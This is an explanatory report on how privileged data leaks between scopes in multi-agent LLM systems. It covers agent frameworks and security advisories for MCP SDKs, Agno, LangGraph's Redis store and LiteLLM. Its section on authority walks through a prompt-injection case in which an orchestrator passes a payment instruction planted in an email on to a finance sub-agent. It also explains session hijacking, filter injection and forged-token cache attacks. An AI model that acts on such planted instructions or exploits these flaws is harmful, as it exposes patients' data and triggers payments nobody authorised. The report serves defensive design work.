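# State scopes in multi-agent LLM systems and how privileged data leaks between them

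## State, scopes and leaks: the terms and an example

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. A multi-agent LLM system uses several of these models for one job. For example, one might talk to the customer while another searches a database and a third sends invoices. The system has to store data between steps. Some of this data is for everyone who uses the application, some is for one customer, and some is for a single conversation. Sometimes data appears where it doesn't belong, such as when one customer's details appear in another customer's answer.

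### Agents and what they keep

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything that looks like memory comes from the software around it, called the harness, which assembles the text for each call, runs tools, stores results and decides when the work is finished. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop that runs them, while others use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more useful for questions about data because it covers all the places where data is stored.

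A tool is a function, such as a database query or a payment, that the harness can run when the model generates a call to it. An agent is a model together with its harness. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An orchestrator is an agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents.

The context is the text the model receives for one call. The harness assembles it anew each time from instructions, messages, tool results and memory items. State is any data the system keeps and can reuse, including variables, message histories, files and caches. It is larger than the context, and the harness draws on it to build the context. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) also counts as state the summaries and "reflections" that agents write about earlier work. These are easy to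 overlook, and a summary can still contain a detail after someone has deleted the original.

Agents keep state because useful work takes more than one call. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a production platform, covering 11.7 million model calls in 948,400 sessions. In the median call, the model read about 70,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and wrote 188. The servers had already processed a median of 98.1% of each call's input while handling earlier calls. Part of this repeated text will be standing instructions, but the system also carries over old messages and tool results.

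### Five scopes on two axes

A scope is the set of parties, and the stretch of time, for which a piece of state should be available. Five scopes cover most of what agent systems store:

- Application scope, or global state, is for data that all users and sessions of one application share.
- User scope is for data about one user that should last across all of that user's sessions.
- Session scope is for data that belongs to one conversation or task thread.
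- Request scope is for data that exists only while the system handles one request or turn. A single turn may take many model calls. (Zheng and colleagues use "request" more narrowly, for one call.)
- Component scope, or node state, is for data private to one agent, tool or workflow step.

A scope defines how long data lasts and who can read it. Application, user, session and request scope run roughly from permanent and public to brief and private, but longer-lived data is not always visible to more agents. The system may delete a request-scoped value within seconds, but until then every agent that handles the request can read it. A password inside one agent may last for years without any other agent reading it.

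Web programmers were using scopes long before anyone built agents. *Jakarta Server Pages*, the Jakarta EE specification for generating web pages in Java, defines page, request, session and application scopes. Each scope determines which code can reach an object and when the server must release it. Only the page that created a page-scoped object can reach it. Every page that processes the same request can reach a request-scoped object, including any page to which the first one forwards the request, and the server releases the object when the request is done. An O'Reilly textbook also explains scope in terms of how long an object is available and whether it is available to one user or to all. The Java specification has no user scope, so a site that wanted to remember a customer between visits had to keep that data somewhere else, usually in a database. Agent systems now promote this kind of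 memory as a feature, and much of their trouble comes from it.

### A clinic with two patients

Suppose a clinic lets its patients, including Ana and Ben, write to an assistant that uses three agents. A booking agent manages the calendar, a billing agent issues invoices and takes payments, and a records agent reads the medical files. The company that runs the assistant also runs it for other clinics on the same servers. This makes each clinic a tenant, an organisation that shares infrastructure with others and must not see their data.

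| Data item | Proper scope | How long it lives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and price list | Application | Until staff change them | All patients, all agents |
| Ana's prescription for an antidepressant | User | As long as the clinic keeps her file | Ana and the agents serving her |
| Ben's remark in today's chat that he has lost his job | Session | Until this conversation ends | Ben and the agents in this conversation |
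| One-time token showing that Ana has logged in | Request | One turn | Every agent handling that turn |
| Security code of Ana's bank card | Component | Until the payment goes through | Billing agent |
| Password for the records database | Component | Until staff change it | Records agent |

The login token and the card code are both short-lived, but they need different scopes. Suppose Ana writes, "Pay my bill and move my appointment to Friday." The booking and billing agents both need the token to act for her, but only the billing agent needs the card code. A programmer who defines scope only by lifetime will put both in the request's shared data, which puts Ana's card code in the booking agent's context. Deleting the code soon afterwards doesn't help if the booking agent has already copied it into a calendar entry.

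### Leaks and contamination

A scope leak happens when data reaches a user, an agent or a channel outside its scope. The most obvious kind is between users. Suppose the harness keeps one searchable memory for all patients. Ben asks whether his tablets could be making him tired, the search returns the closest match, a note about Ana's antidepressant, and the reply to Ben mentions it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, lists this among the reasons a filter on the final answer is no longer enough, because what an agent writes to memory in one session can come up in another session with a different person.

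Data can leak between sessions even when only one user is involved. While disputing an invoice on Monday, Ben tells an assistant that he has lost his job. On Thursday he uses the same assistant to book a vaccination while his sister sits beside him, and it offers to spread the cost "now that you are out of work". The assistant has disclosed his job loss in front of her, although nobody broke into the system and the data never left Ben's account. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a secretary agent schedules a health appointment and then books a flight. The agent copies "recent heart surgery" from the appointment into the special-requests field of the flight booking without the user's explicit consent.

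A leak between agents can happen without any patient seeing it. Suppose the booking agent asks the records agent how long Ana's next appointment should be. The answer "forty minutes" would be enough, but the records agent sends back the whole entry from her file, and the booking agent pastes it into a calendar that the reception staff can read. Lahjouji and Colaco say the channel between agents is frequently overlooked because the end user never sees it.

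Data can also move from a narrow scope into a wider one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them to a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals an unpublished research direction. At the clinic, the records agent might add a tip to the notes that all agents share, saying that patients on antidepressants, like Ana, need longer appointments. This would move her prescription from user scope to application scope, and deleting her file would leave the tip in place.

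Contamination is a different fault, in which state from one scope wrongly changes behaviour in another. It can occur without revealing anything. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a clinical database. One user asks for a count of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the explanation. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no sign of an error. The same could easily happen at the clinic. Ana tells the booking agent that by "morning" she means before nine, because she starts work at half past nine. The agent saves this as a general rule. When Ben asks for a morning appointment, the agent tells him there are none, though half past ten is free. Ben doesn't get his appointment, even though he has learned nothing about Ana.

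Security engineers have long distinguished between similar faults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, separates unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification. These categories match leaks and contamination closely but imperfectly, because every write in the "last year" case was authorised. The mistake was reading the stored rule back for someone to whom it never applied.

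### Whose authority

Saltzer and Schroeder also define the terms for permissions. A privilege is a permission to read or write something or to take an action. A principal is whoever holds such permissions and answers for their use; in agent systems this can be a person, an organisation or an agent. Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Ana's prescription is in user scope, so any agent serving Ana could read it; least privilege would let only the records agent do so. Their principle of least common mechanism is that users should share as little machinery as possible, because each shared variable is "a potential information path between users". A common memory for all patients is such a path. Agents tend to conflict with both principles, and Lahjouji and Colaco observe that they often hold broader permissions than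 any single task requires.

Broad permissions lead to a failure that programmers call the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from a true or nearly true story. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its machines. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one day a user gave its name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority to use for each write. Hardy argues that the compiler's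 code was correct when written and became wrong when the programmers later gave it the extra permission.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for this in LLM agents. Let R be the set of allowed (party, resource) pairs. An agent that opens a resource for a user is a confused deputy when (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is. For example, Ben asks what Ana is taking. (Ben, Ana's file) is not in R but (records agent, Ana's file) is, so if the agent answers, it uses its own access to give Ben information he isn't allowed to see. A login check won't catch this, because Ben is logged in as himself.

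The problem is worse with a second agent, because a booking agent that has no access to medical files may still be able to ask the records agent, which does. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), LLM agents are particularly prone to granting such requests because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. The request may also come from an attacker instead of a user. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text calling for a payment, and the orchestrator passes this on to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service makes the payment because the credential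 is valid.

An access check was missing there. This is a decision, made by ordinary code outside the model, on whether a given principal may read or write a given item. Giving an agent a limited set of tools is a weaker measure. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, separates the question of which tools an agent has from the question of whether this call, with these values, is allowed. The billing agent needs a refund tool, but that doesn't mean it may refund any amount to any account. The timing of checks also matters. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and distrusted systems that reuse the result of an earlier check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for interrupting the agents at once if a permission is withdrawn halfway through a long task.

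### No partitions inside a context

All these checks work on data before it enters a context, or on an action after the model has proposed it. Between those two points there are no scope boundaries to check against, because the harness joins instructions, messages, files and tool results into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. According to Anthropic, the transformer, the architecture behind these models, lets every token attend to every other, which gives n² pairs for n tokens. Nothing in the architecture records whose data each token is. Once Ana's prescription is in the context, the model can use it in any sentence it writes, including one to Ben.

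Harnesses mark off parts of the text by labelling messages as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and by wrapping documents in tags. A short working note, *LLM context is composed without scoping*, compares these markers to naming conventions in a programming language that has no modules, because they help but nothing enforces them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the same point about instructions and data. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such markings as an overlay on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two", and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that there is only ever "next token" inside the model.

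Developers can train models to respect the markers, and a good model will usually keep Ana's prescription out of a reply to Ben, but only the model's behaviour keeps it out. The openness is also useful. A user who asks once for a more formal tone gets it for the rest of the conversation, because the model can still read the request.

A firm boundary therefore has to run between contexts. The harness can give a sub-agent a fresh context with only what its task needs and take back a short result, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. That result can still leak the patient's diagnosis, which takes far fewer tokens. The other option is to attach a label, a tag that travels with the data and records who may see it or how far to trust it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, which marked each output file with the highest classification of anything the program had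 read. If the harness applied a similar rule to a context that holds both patients' files, every reply would inherit both restrictions, and the harness couldn't send even the opening hours to Ana or Ben.

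## What agent frameworks say their scopes do

Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the storage, the links between agents and the scopes. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a useful main example because it names its scopes. It has counterparts for four of the five scopes in the clinic example but none for component scope, so it offers no obvious place for data that only one agent should read. ADK's release notes date version 2.0 to May 2026 for Python, June for Go and August for TypeScript.

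### Prefixes and identifiers

ADK stores state as pairs of a key and a value, such as `requested_day` and "Friday". The start of the key sets the scope. ADK's *State* defines four cases:

- A key without a prefix belongs to one session, which is ADK's term for a conversation thread.
- A key that starts with `user:` belongs to one user and is available in all of that user's sessions with the application.
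- A key that starts with `app:` belongs to the application and is available to all its users.
- A key that starts with `temp:` lasts for one invocation, which runs from the user's message to the final output for it.

ADK defines these scopes using an application name, a user ID and a session ID. It stores an `app:` key under the application name and a `user:` key under the application name and user ID. It needs all three identifiers to find a session and the unprefixed keys in it. A `temp:` key belongs to the current invocation and shouldn't reach permanent storage.

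None of the identifiers stands for a tenant. If the company in the clinic example runs every clinic under one application name, an `app:` price list reaches patients at all of them. Two patients numbered 1042 at different clinics would even share their `user:` keys. The company can avoid both problems by giving each clinic its own application name, but it has to think of doing so.

How long a key lasts also depends on the storage service. The in-memory service loses everything when the program restarts, including `app:` keys. The database service and Google's Vertex AI service keep everything except `temp:` keys.

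An agent changes state through an event, a record of something that happened in the session, such as a message or a tool result. The event carries a `state_delta`, which lists the keys to change and their new values. The `append_event` function adds the event to the session's history and stores each value in the place its key's prefix specifies. Developers rarely write the delta by hand. A tool can assign a value to the `state` object it receives, and ADK records the change in the next event. If a developer fetches a session from storage and edits its state directly, no event records the change, and the persistent services will probably not save it.

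The history can also keep values after they disappear from the current state. pkg.go.dev's *session* (2026), the reference for version 2.2.0 of the Go edition, says `AppendEvent` removes temporary keys from an event, so the other changes stay in it. If a tool sets `user:prescription` during Ana's session on Monday, that session's history also contains the value, and overwriting the key on Thursday doesn't change that copy.

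### One request from Ana

Ana writes, "Pay my bill and move my appointment to Friday." The clinic's web server has checked her login and calls ADK with the application name `clinic`, the user ID `ana` and the session ID `s17`. An orchestrator will pass the payment request to the billing agent and then the appointment change to the booking agent.

First, the storage service fetches the session. In ADK's *InMemorySessionService*, the service merges the scopes at this point by adding the `app:` and `user:` keys to the session's own. The state therefore contains `app:opening_hours` and `user:prescription` before any agent starts, even though paying a bill doesn't require the prescription.

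Next, a callback saves Ana's login token as `temp:login_token`. A callback is a function that ADK runs at a fixed point, such as just before an agent starts. The billing agent's payment tool reads the token, takes the card's security code from a payment form, and stores the code as `temp:card_code` until the payment goes through. This seems sensible because Google recommends `temp:` for data that passes between tool calls within one invocation. When the payment succeeds, the tool sets `payment_status` to "paid".

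The booking agent then takes over. Its instructions contain the placeholder `{payment_status}`, because the clinic wants debts settled before it moves an appointment. ADK replaces the placeholder with "paid" and calls the model, which moves the appointment. After the final reply, ADK discards the temporary keys.

| Key | What ADK ties it to | After the turn | Can the booking agent's code read it? |
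|---|---|---|---|
| `app:opening_hours` | The application | Stays, for all patients | Yes |
| `user:prescription` | Ana | Stays, for all her sessions | Yes |
| `payment_status` | Session `s17` | Stays, for this session | Yes |
| `temp:login_token` | This invocation | Gone | Yes |
| `temp:card_code` | This invocation | Gone | Yes |

The booking agent needs the login token and the payment status, and it might use the opening hours. It doesn't need the prescription or the card code. Those two values reach its model only if a template, a tool or some other code copies them into the context, so a careful programmer can keep them out. But a single tool that returns the whole state for convenience would put all five values into the context.

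### Who can read a key

Google Cloud's table of the four scopes has a "Visible to" column. Unprefixed keys are visible to all agents in the session, `user:` keys to all agents and sessions for that user, and `app:` keys to all agents and all users. These three entries limit visibility by user and session, but not by agent.

The table describes `temp:` as visible only to "the current agent within the active invocation", which would amount to component scope and protect Ana's card code. Further down the same page, however, Google recommends a pattern in which one sub-agent writes data to `temp:` and downstream agents read it. ADK's reference confirms that a parent agent passes its invocation context to its sub-agents, so the whole chain shares one invocation ID and one set of `temp:` keys. ADK's guide to multi-agent systems describes this as ideal for data that matters only in the current turn.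 A programmer who relied on the table and stored the card code in `temp:` would have let the booking agent read it.

The programming interface fits this reading. In the Go edition, code reads state with `Get`, which takes a key, or `All`, which returns every pair. Neither call identifies the requesting agent, so the call gives no basis for refusing one agent and serving another. A read-only version of the state object prevents writes but does not restrict reads. The TypeScript edition has an optional schema that declares which keys the state may hold and the type of each. ADK checks changes against the schema but not reads, and it exempts prefixed keys, including `user:` and `app:` keys, whose values are shared most widely.

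Writing is just as open. A single assignment to `app:booking_tips` is enough to put the tip about patients on antidepressants "like Ana" into every patient's sessions. If a programmer gives the agents a general "remember this" tool and lets the model fill in the key, the model also chooses the scope.

An ADK prefix therefore determines where a value goes and how long it lasts, but doesn't restrict any agent's access to it. Only one entry in Google's documentation suggests otherwise, and it conflicts with the rest. To keep a value from some agents, a developer has to use other means, such as holding the card code in a variable inside the payment tool or running agents in separate sandboxes.

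The prefixes offer more separation between users. When Ben sends a message, the service merges in the `user:` keys for `ben`, but not Ana's. This works only if the identifiers are right. In Go, the application requests a session by passing the application name, user ID and session ID as plain strings. ADK can generate a missing session ID when it creates a session, but the application has to know who the user is. If the clinic's web server took the user ID from a field in the browser's request instead of from the login, Ben could enter `ana` and ADK would, as designed, load her keys.

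### Separate histories, shared state

ADK does isolate agents from each other in one respect, the message history that goes into their contexts. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* lists "scope by default" among ADK's design principles, meaning that each model call and sub-agent sees only the context it requires. According to ADK's *Build collaborative agent teams*, each sub-agent that carries out a delegated task and then returns gets its own branch of the session. When these sub-agents run in parallel, ADK includes only events from a sub-agent's own branch in its context. The Go edition has a similar rule, under which an event enters an agent's prompt history only if the event's `IsolationScope` field exactly matches the agent's.

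These rules apply to events in the prompt history, and Google doesn't extend them to `session.state`. Its documentation is inconsistent about agents that run in parallel. ADK's *Parallel template workflow agent* says that branches don't automatically share history or state while they run. The multi-agent guide says that all parallel agents use the same `session.state`, and it advises developers to choose distinct keys so that the agents don't overwrite each other's results. The guide is more convincing, partly because the example on the parallel page has three research agents save their results to state for a fourth agent to read afterwards. Google now recommends other workflow types, but the old ones still run, and it is safer to assume that their agents can read each other's keys.

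When an agent is turned into a tool, ADK forwards any state changes it made to the calling agent along with its result, so the two agents are less separate than they appear. If the records agent saved a diagnosis to state while working out the length of an appointment, the calling agent would receive the diagnosis as well as the answer, "forty minutes".

Version 2.0 offers a narrower way to pass data. ADK's *Data handling for agent workflows* describes workflows as graphs whose nodes are agents or ordinary functions. A node can return an `output`, which goes to the next node, or change the `state`, which all later nodes can read. For these workflows in Go, Google recommends passing data as output and using state only for values that tools, callbacks or instruction templates need. A programmer can also attach a schema to the output. If the records agent's schema has one field, a number of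 minutes, the agent can return 40 but has no field for the name of a drug. Passing data as output with a schema is the closest ADK comes to component scope, and it depends on the programmer not also saving the same data to state.

### LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, also arranges agents as nodes in a graph. By default, the agents all share one state. In the LangChain forum thread *Handling sensitive data in LangGraph's shared State (Found an interesting paper)*, yagobski compares this state to a shared memory that every node can potentially read and write.

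LangGraph 1.0, from October 2025, gives developers several ways to limit access to state. The graph can have an input schema and an output schema, which limit what a caller passes in and gets back. A node can declare a smaller schema, and LangGraph then passes it only those keys. Nodes can also exchange private state through keys that aren't in the main schema. If only the billing nodes declare a schema with `card_code` in it, the booking node doesn't receive the code. This gives LangGraph a usable form of component scope, which ADK's prefixes lack. But it depends on how programmers write their nodes. Anyone who adds the private schema to another node gives that node the card code too, and LangGraph doesn't check whether the node should have it.

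LangGraph saves the graph's state under a thread ID, and a later call with the same ID continues the conversation from that state. Developers put data that should outlast the thread in a separate store under a namespace, which is a series of labels such as `ana` and `preferences`. The data has user scope only if the developer includes a user ID among the labels. A developer who files everything under `preferences` alone creates application scope, perhaps without noticing.

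In the forum thread, yagobski favours nested graphs whose schemas expose only part of the state to certain agents. Another suggestion there is to keep personal data out of the state. Agents would work with a placeholder such as "USER_123", and only a few designated nodes could replace it with the real e-mail address.

The OpenAI Agents SDK mainly separates what code can access from what the model receives. In its 2025 versions, a developer can pass a "context" object into a run. Every agent and tool in the run can use this object, but despite its name, the SDK doesn't send it to the model. If the developer stores Ana's login token there, tools can use it, and no model can repeat it unless a tool returns it. The object is a poor place for her card code if the booking agent's tools shouldn't have it, because they get the same object.

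The models receive the conversation as input. When one agent hands over to another, the new agent receives the earlier conversation by default, but the developer can attach a filter to shorten it. An agent called as a tool starts with the input that the calling model writes for it. Between runs, the SDK can save the conversation as a session under an ID that the developer chooses. The SDK has no separate scope for a user or for the whole application, so a clinic would keep user-wide or application-wide data in its own database.

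### A memory in which the model chooses the scope

In the three frameworks, a programmer normally decides where a value belongs. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a memory system that gives much of this decision to a language model. After each turn, a small model extracts up to ten facts from the conversation. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "user", "lives_in" and "Toronto", and the model adds a confidence score and a scope. User scope is for facts about the person, agent scope for the state of one agent, and flow scope for a group of agents working on a shared task.

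A rule engine, which is ordinary code, then discards facts with a confidence below 0.3, removes duplicates and replaces facts that new ones contradict. It also decides how long to keep each fact. Personal details and preferences go straight into long-term memory, while a passing detail expires after 24 hours if nothing has used it. Expired facts stay in the database, marked as inactive.

Unlike ADK's prefixes, NeuSymMS uses scope to decide what enters a prompt. It includes only user facts, up to a limit of about 30, and leaves out agent and flow facts so that the contents of a résumé or other third-party document don't become part of the user's profile. This is a sensible defence against contamination, but it does little to prevent leaks between agents. Ana's antidepressant prescription is a user fact, and the system ranks facts by lifetime, frequency of use and recency. The ranking doesn't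 depend on which agent is requesting the facts or for what purpose, so the booking agent could easily receive the prescription.

The defence also depends on correct labels. If Ana pasted in a letter about her mother's diagnosis and the model recorded it as a fact about Ana, the error could turn up in her later sessions with any agent. Sultan and colleagues mention safeguards against misclassification without explaining them. They leave quantitative evaluation to future work and give no figure for how often the model picks the wrong scope.

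| Framework | Scopes offered | Default visibility | Who supplies the user or session identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADK 2.x | Application, user, session and request | Agents can read every key in the merged state | The application supplies the user ID; ADK can generate a session ID |
| LangGraph 1.0 | Session through threads; component through schemas; user and application through namespaces | All nodes that use the main schema share its keys | The caller supplies the thread ID; the developer puts the user ID in the namespace |
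| OpenAI Agents SDK (2025) | Request through the context object; session through saved history | Agents and tools in a run share the object; a handoff passes on the conversation | The developer supplies the session ID; there is no built-in user scope |
| NeuSymMS | User, agent and flow | User facts enter prompts whichever agent is serving the user; agent and flow facts don't | The platform's login identifies the user; a model labels the scope |

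### From documentation to running code

Documentation is good evidence of what a framework's makers intend and of what developers get by default. When it describes all agents as sharing a state, there is little reason to doubt it, because no company gains by understating its product's protections. Promises that data stays private or disappears need testing against the code. For example, until a correction in 2026, ADK's storage service for Firestore, a Google database, filtered out `app:` and `user:` keys when it saved a session's state but kept `temp:` keys, which were supposed to be discarded.

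Developers also use scopes in ways the documentation doesn't describe. In the bug report *Agentspace authorization access tokens no longer available in ToolContext.state*, babeal says Google's Agentspace platform passed access tokens for outside services to agents under `temp:` keys. The tokens stopped appearing there with version 1.17.0 of ADK, which broke integrations that relied on them. babeal suspected a change that removed temporary keys when ADK created a session. ADK's description of the prefix recommends it for intermediate calculations, flags and data passed between tool calls, and doesn't mention credentials passed in by another platform.

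On the LangGraph forum, yagobski asked another developer whether they separated privileges in the graph or relied on instructions to the agents. The developer said they mostly relied on instructions in the system prompt, but agreed that agents could get around them.

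## Vulnerability records and incident reports

When maintainers of a published library find that it leaks data, they often issue an advisory that lists the affected versions and explains the fault. Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity rating out of 10. The rating estimates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how often the flaw has leaked data. Most of the cases below come from one of three programming errors: keeping one request's data in a shared object, failing to check an identifier, or using a cache key that is too coarse.

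### One request's data in a shared object

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and an MCP client in the harness sends requests to it. The official TypeScript SDK had a flaw that could send one client's response to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and gives its severity as 7.1.

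In the kit, a server object holds the tools and a transport object carries messages to and from clients. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes what could go wrong when a programmer reused either object. Suppose the clinic keeps its medical files behind an MCP server, and its assistant opens a separate client for each patient's conversation. The programmer has created a single transport at start-up and uses it for every request.

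1. Ana's client asks for her prescription. Clients built with the kit number their messages from 0, and this one is number 4. The transport notes in a table that the response to number 4 goes to Ana's connection.
2. While the server is still fetching her file, Ben's client sends its own number 4. The transport overwrites the entry, which now points to Ben's connection.
3. The server finishes Ana's request and passes the response to the transport.
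4. The transport looks up number 4 and sends Ana's prescription to Ben's connection, where a client is waiting for a response with that number.

The table entry concerned one message and its answer, so it belonged in request scope, but the programmer had put it in application scope by sharing the object that contained it. Message numbers were unique only within one client, which would have been enough if each client had its own table. The error occurred without an attacker when two patients sent requests at about the same time, and it affected every type of request.

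Reusing the server object caused a different fault. The object keeps a reference to one transport, and connecting a second client silently replaced that reference. If Ana's request was still running, a progress message meant for her, or a server request for more information from her, could go to Ben. These messages leaked silently only if the numbers collided again; otherwise the kit raised an error. Notices the server sent outside any request always went to the client that had connected last.

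The advisory contradicts itself on whether final responses could also go to the wrong connection when only the server object was shared. It first says they are routed correctly, and its checklist treats servers that only return results as safe. But its detailed explanation describes a request that arrives on the old connection after a new one has taken over. The response goes to the new connection, and the client that sent the request waits until it times out. The detailed explanation is more convincing because it gives the order of events and links to the code responsible.

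"Stateless" servers, which keep no session between requests, were the most exposed. In stateful mode, the maintainers' sample code creates a transport for each session and stores it under the session's ID, so Ana's number 4 and Ben's number 4 go into different tables. A stateless server has no session to attach a transport to, but its transport still has to store the destination of each answer until it sends the answer. A programmer could easily overlook this request-scoped state and use one transport for everybody.

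Version 1.26.0 blocks sharing by raising an error if a program connects a server object that already has a transport, or gives a stateless transport a second request. Requests still running when a connection closes can also no longer send messages through its replacement. Programmers who had shared these objects now have to create new ones for each request or session, as the advisory already recommended for anyone who couldn't upgrade.

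GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), published in April, describes the same flaw in Vercel's package mcp-handler, which accepted the faulty versions of the kit until its own version 1.1.0. According to the advisory, concurrent clients could share authentication context as well as tool results. Sharing authentication context is potentially worse than misdirecting a reply, because a tool that relied on the wrong client's login could act with that client's permissions.

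A similar error in Agno, a multi-agent framework, mixed up session state directly. Developers can pass a `session_state` to an agent or a team of agents when they start a run. OSV's *GHSA-vw84-hprm-cxmm* (2025) reports that versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.1 could save this state to the wrong session under heavy concurrent use. The flaw, CVE-2025-64168, is also rated 7.1. Miggo's *CVE-2025-64168*, a third-party analysis of the patch, traces it to tool definitions that Agno stored in variables shared between runs. Each run attached its own session state to its tools. If Ben's run replaced the shared definitions before Ana's run had finished, her run continued with his data. Version 2.2.2 keeps the definitions in variables local to each run.

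Because Agno saved the state, a collision lasting milliseconds could leave Ben's data in Ana's session permanently and contaminate her later turns.

*Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, a post by the user arun477 on Agno's forum, had described the same symptoms. arun477 reported that two agents with different session IDs kept separate message histories but often ended up with identical session state. This happened when the agents ran as threads, which share memory, and stopped when they ran as separate processes. The report predates version 2.0.0, so it may concern a different bug. It still shows why such faults are hard to spot, because a developer who checked only the message histories would have found nothing wrong.

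ChatGPT had a comparable failure in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information. The library kept a pool of connections and reused each one after a request had finished. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the response, the response stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could receive that response, even if the two requests came from different users.

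The leftover data was usually the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it matched the type the server expected, and the server accepted it as valid. The fault became more frequent at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Some confirmation e-mails went to the wrong subscribers.

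After the library's maintainers fixed the bug, OpenAI added a check that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. The check can catch mixed-up responses whatever their cause, not just those caused by this bug.

### A missing identifier check

The shared-object failures could happen in normal use when the system was busy, but the next group required an attacker, or at least someone using an identifier that wasn't theirs.

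MCP's Python SDK had such a flaw, CVE-2026-52869, also rated 7.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) explains that the server looked up a session by its ID alone. It checked that a request carried a valid login token, but not that the token belonged to whoever had started the session. If Ben learned the ID of Ana's session, he could log in as himself and send messages in her session. The replies went to Ana under the protocol's older connection method and to Ben under the newer one.

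The session IDs are long and random, so an attacker would have to find one in a log or in network traffic rather than guess it. Stateless servers weren't affected because they had no sessions to take over. A programmer who switched to stateless mode would have avoided this flaw but could have been exposed to the shared transport problem in the TypeScript kit.

Since version 1.27.2, the Python kit has recorded the principal that created each session and answered requests from any other principal as if the session didn't exist. This check may still be too coarse for a service like the clinic's. If the assistant connects to the MCP server under one client identity for all patients, Ana and Ben look like the same principal. OSV therefore advises such services to ensure that their token verification also supplies the individual user's identity. The same problem arises when a service checks only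 the tenant, as one memory service did.

The kit for Ruby had a similar problem, CVE-2026-33946, which its maintainers fixed in version 0.9.2. According to GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), anyone who obtained a valid session ID could hijack the session. The Ruby and Python kits, which implement the same protocol, both accepted a value meant for finding a session as proof of the right to use it. The Ruby advisory came out in March 2026 and the Python one in July.

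An identifier check can also be present and still fail. LangGraph can save a thread's state as a series of checkpoints in a Redis database. When an application requested a thread's checkpoints, the storage package built a query that included the thread ID as a condition, but it also inserted any search filters as plain text. GitHub's *GHSA-5MX2-W598-339M* (2026) explains that an attacker who controlled a filter could insert search operators that made the thread condition ineffective. The query would then return checkpoints from every thread, including other users' conversations.

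This flaw, CVE-2026-27022, could expose users only if the application let them supply filter values, for example to search their own history, and relied on thread IDs to keep them apart. Version 1.0.2 restores the thread condition by treating special characters in filters as ordinary text, but the application must still decide whether Ben may request a given thread.

### A cache key that is too coarse

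A cache stores an answer under a key so that the system doesn't have to work it out again. If the answer depends on who is asking, the key has to identify that person. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different model providers, broke this rule with its cache of user identities.

With one type of login enabled, LiteLLM cached each user's identity under the first 20 characters of their login token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) notes that tokens signed with the same algorithm share these characters, because each token begins with a description of how the issuer signed it. An attacker without an account could create a token with a matching start and receive a cached user's identity and permissions. The advisory describes only attacks, but two honest users whose tokens were signed with the same algorithm would also have shared a cache key, so one could presumably have received the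 other's identity by accident.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) rates the flaw 9.4, but on a newer version of the scale than the one used for the 7.1 ratings. The login option was off by default, and most installations weren't affected. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0.

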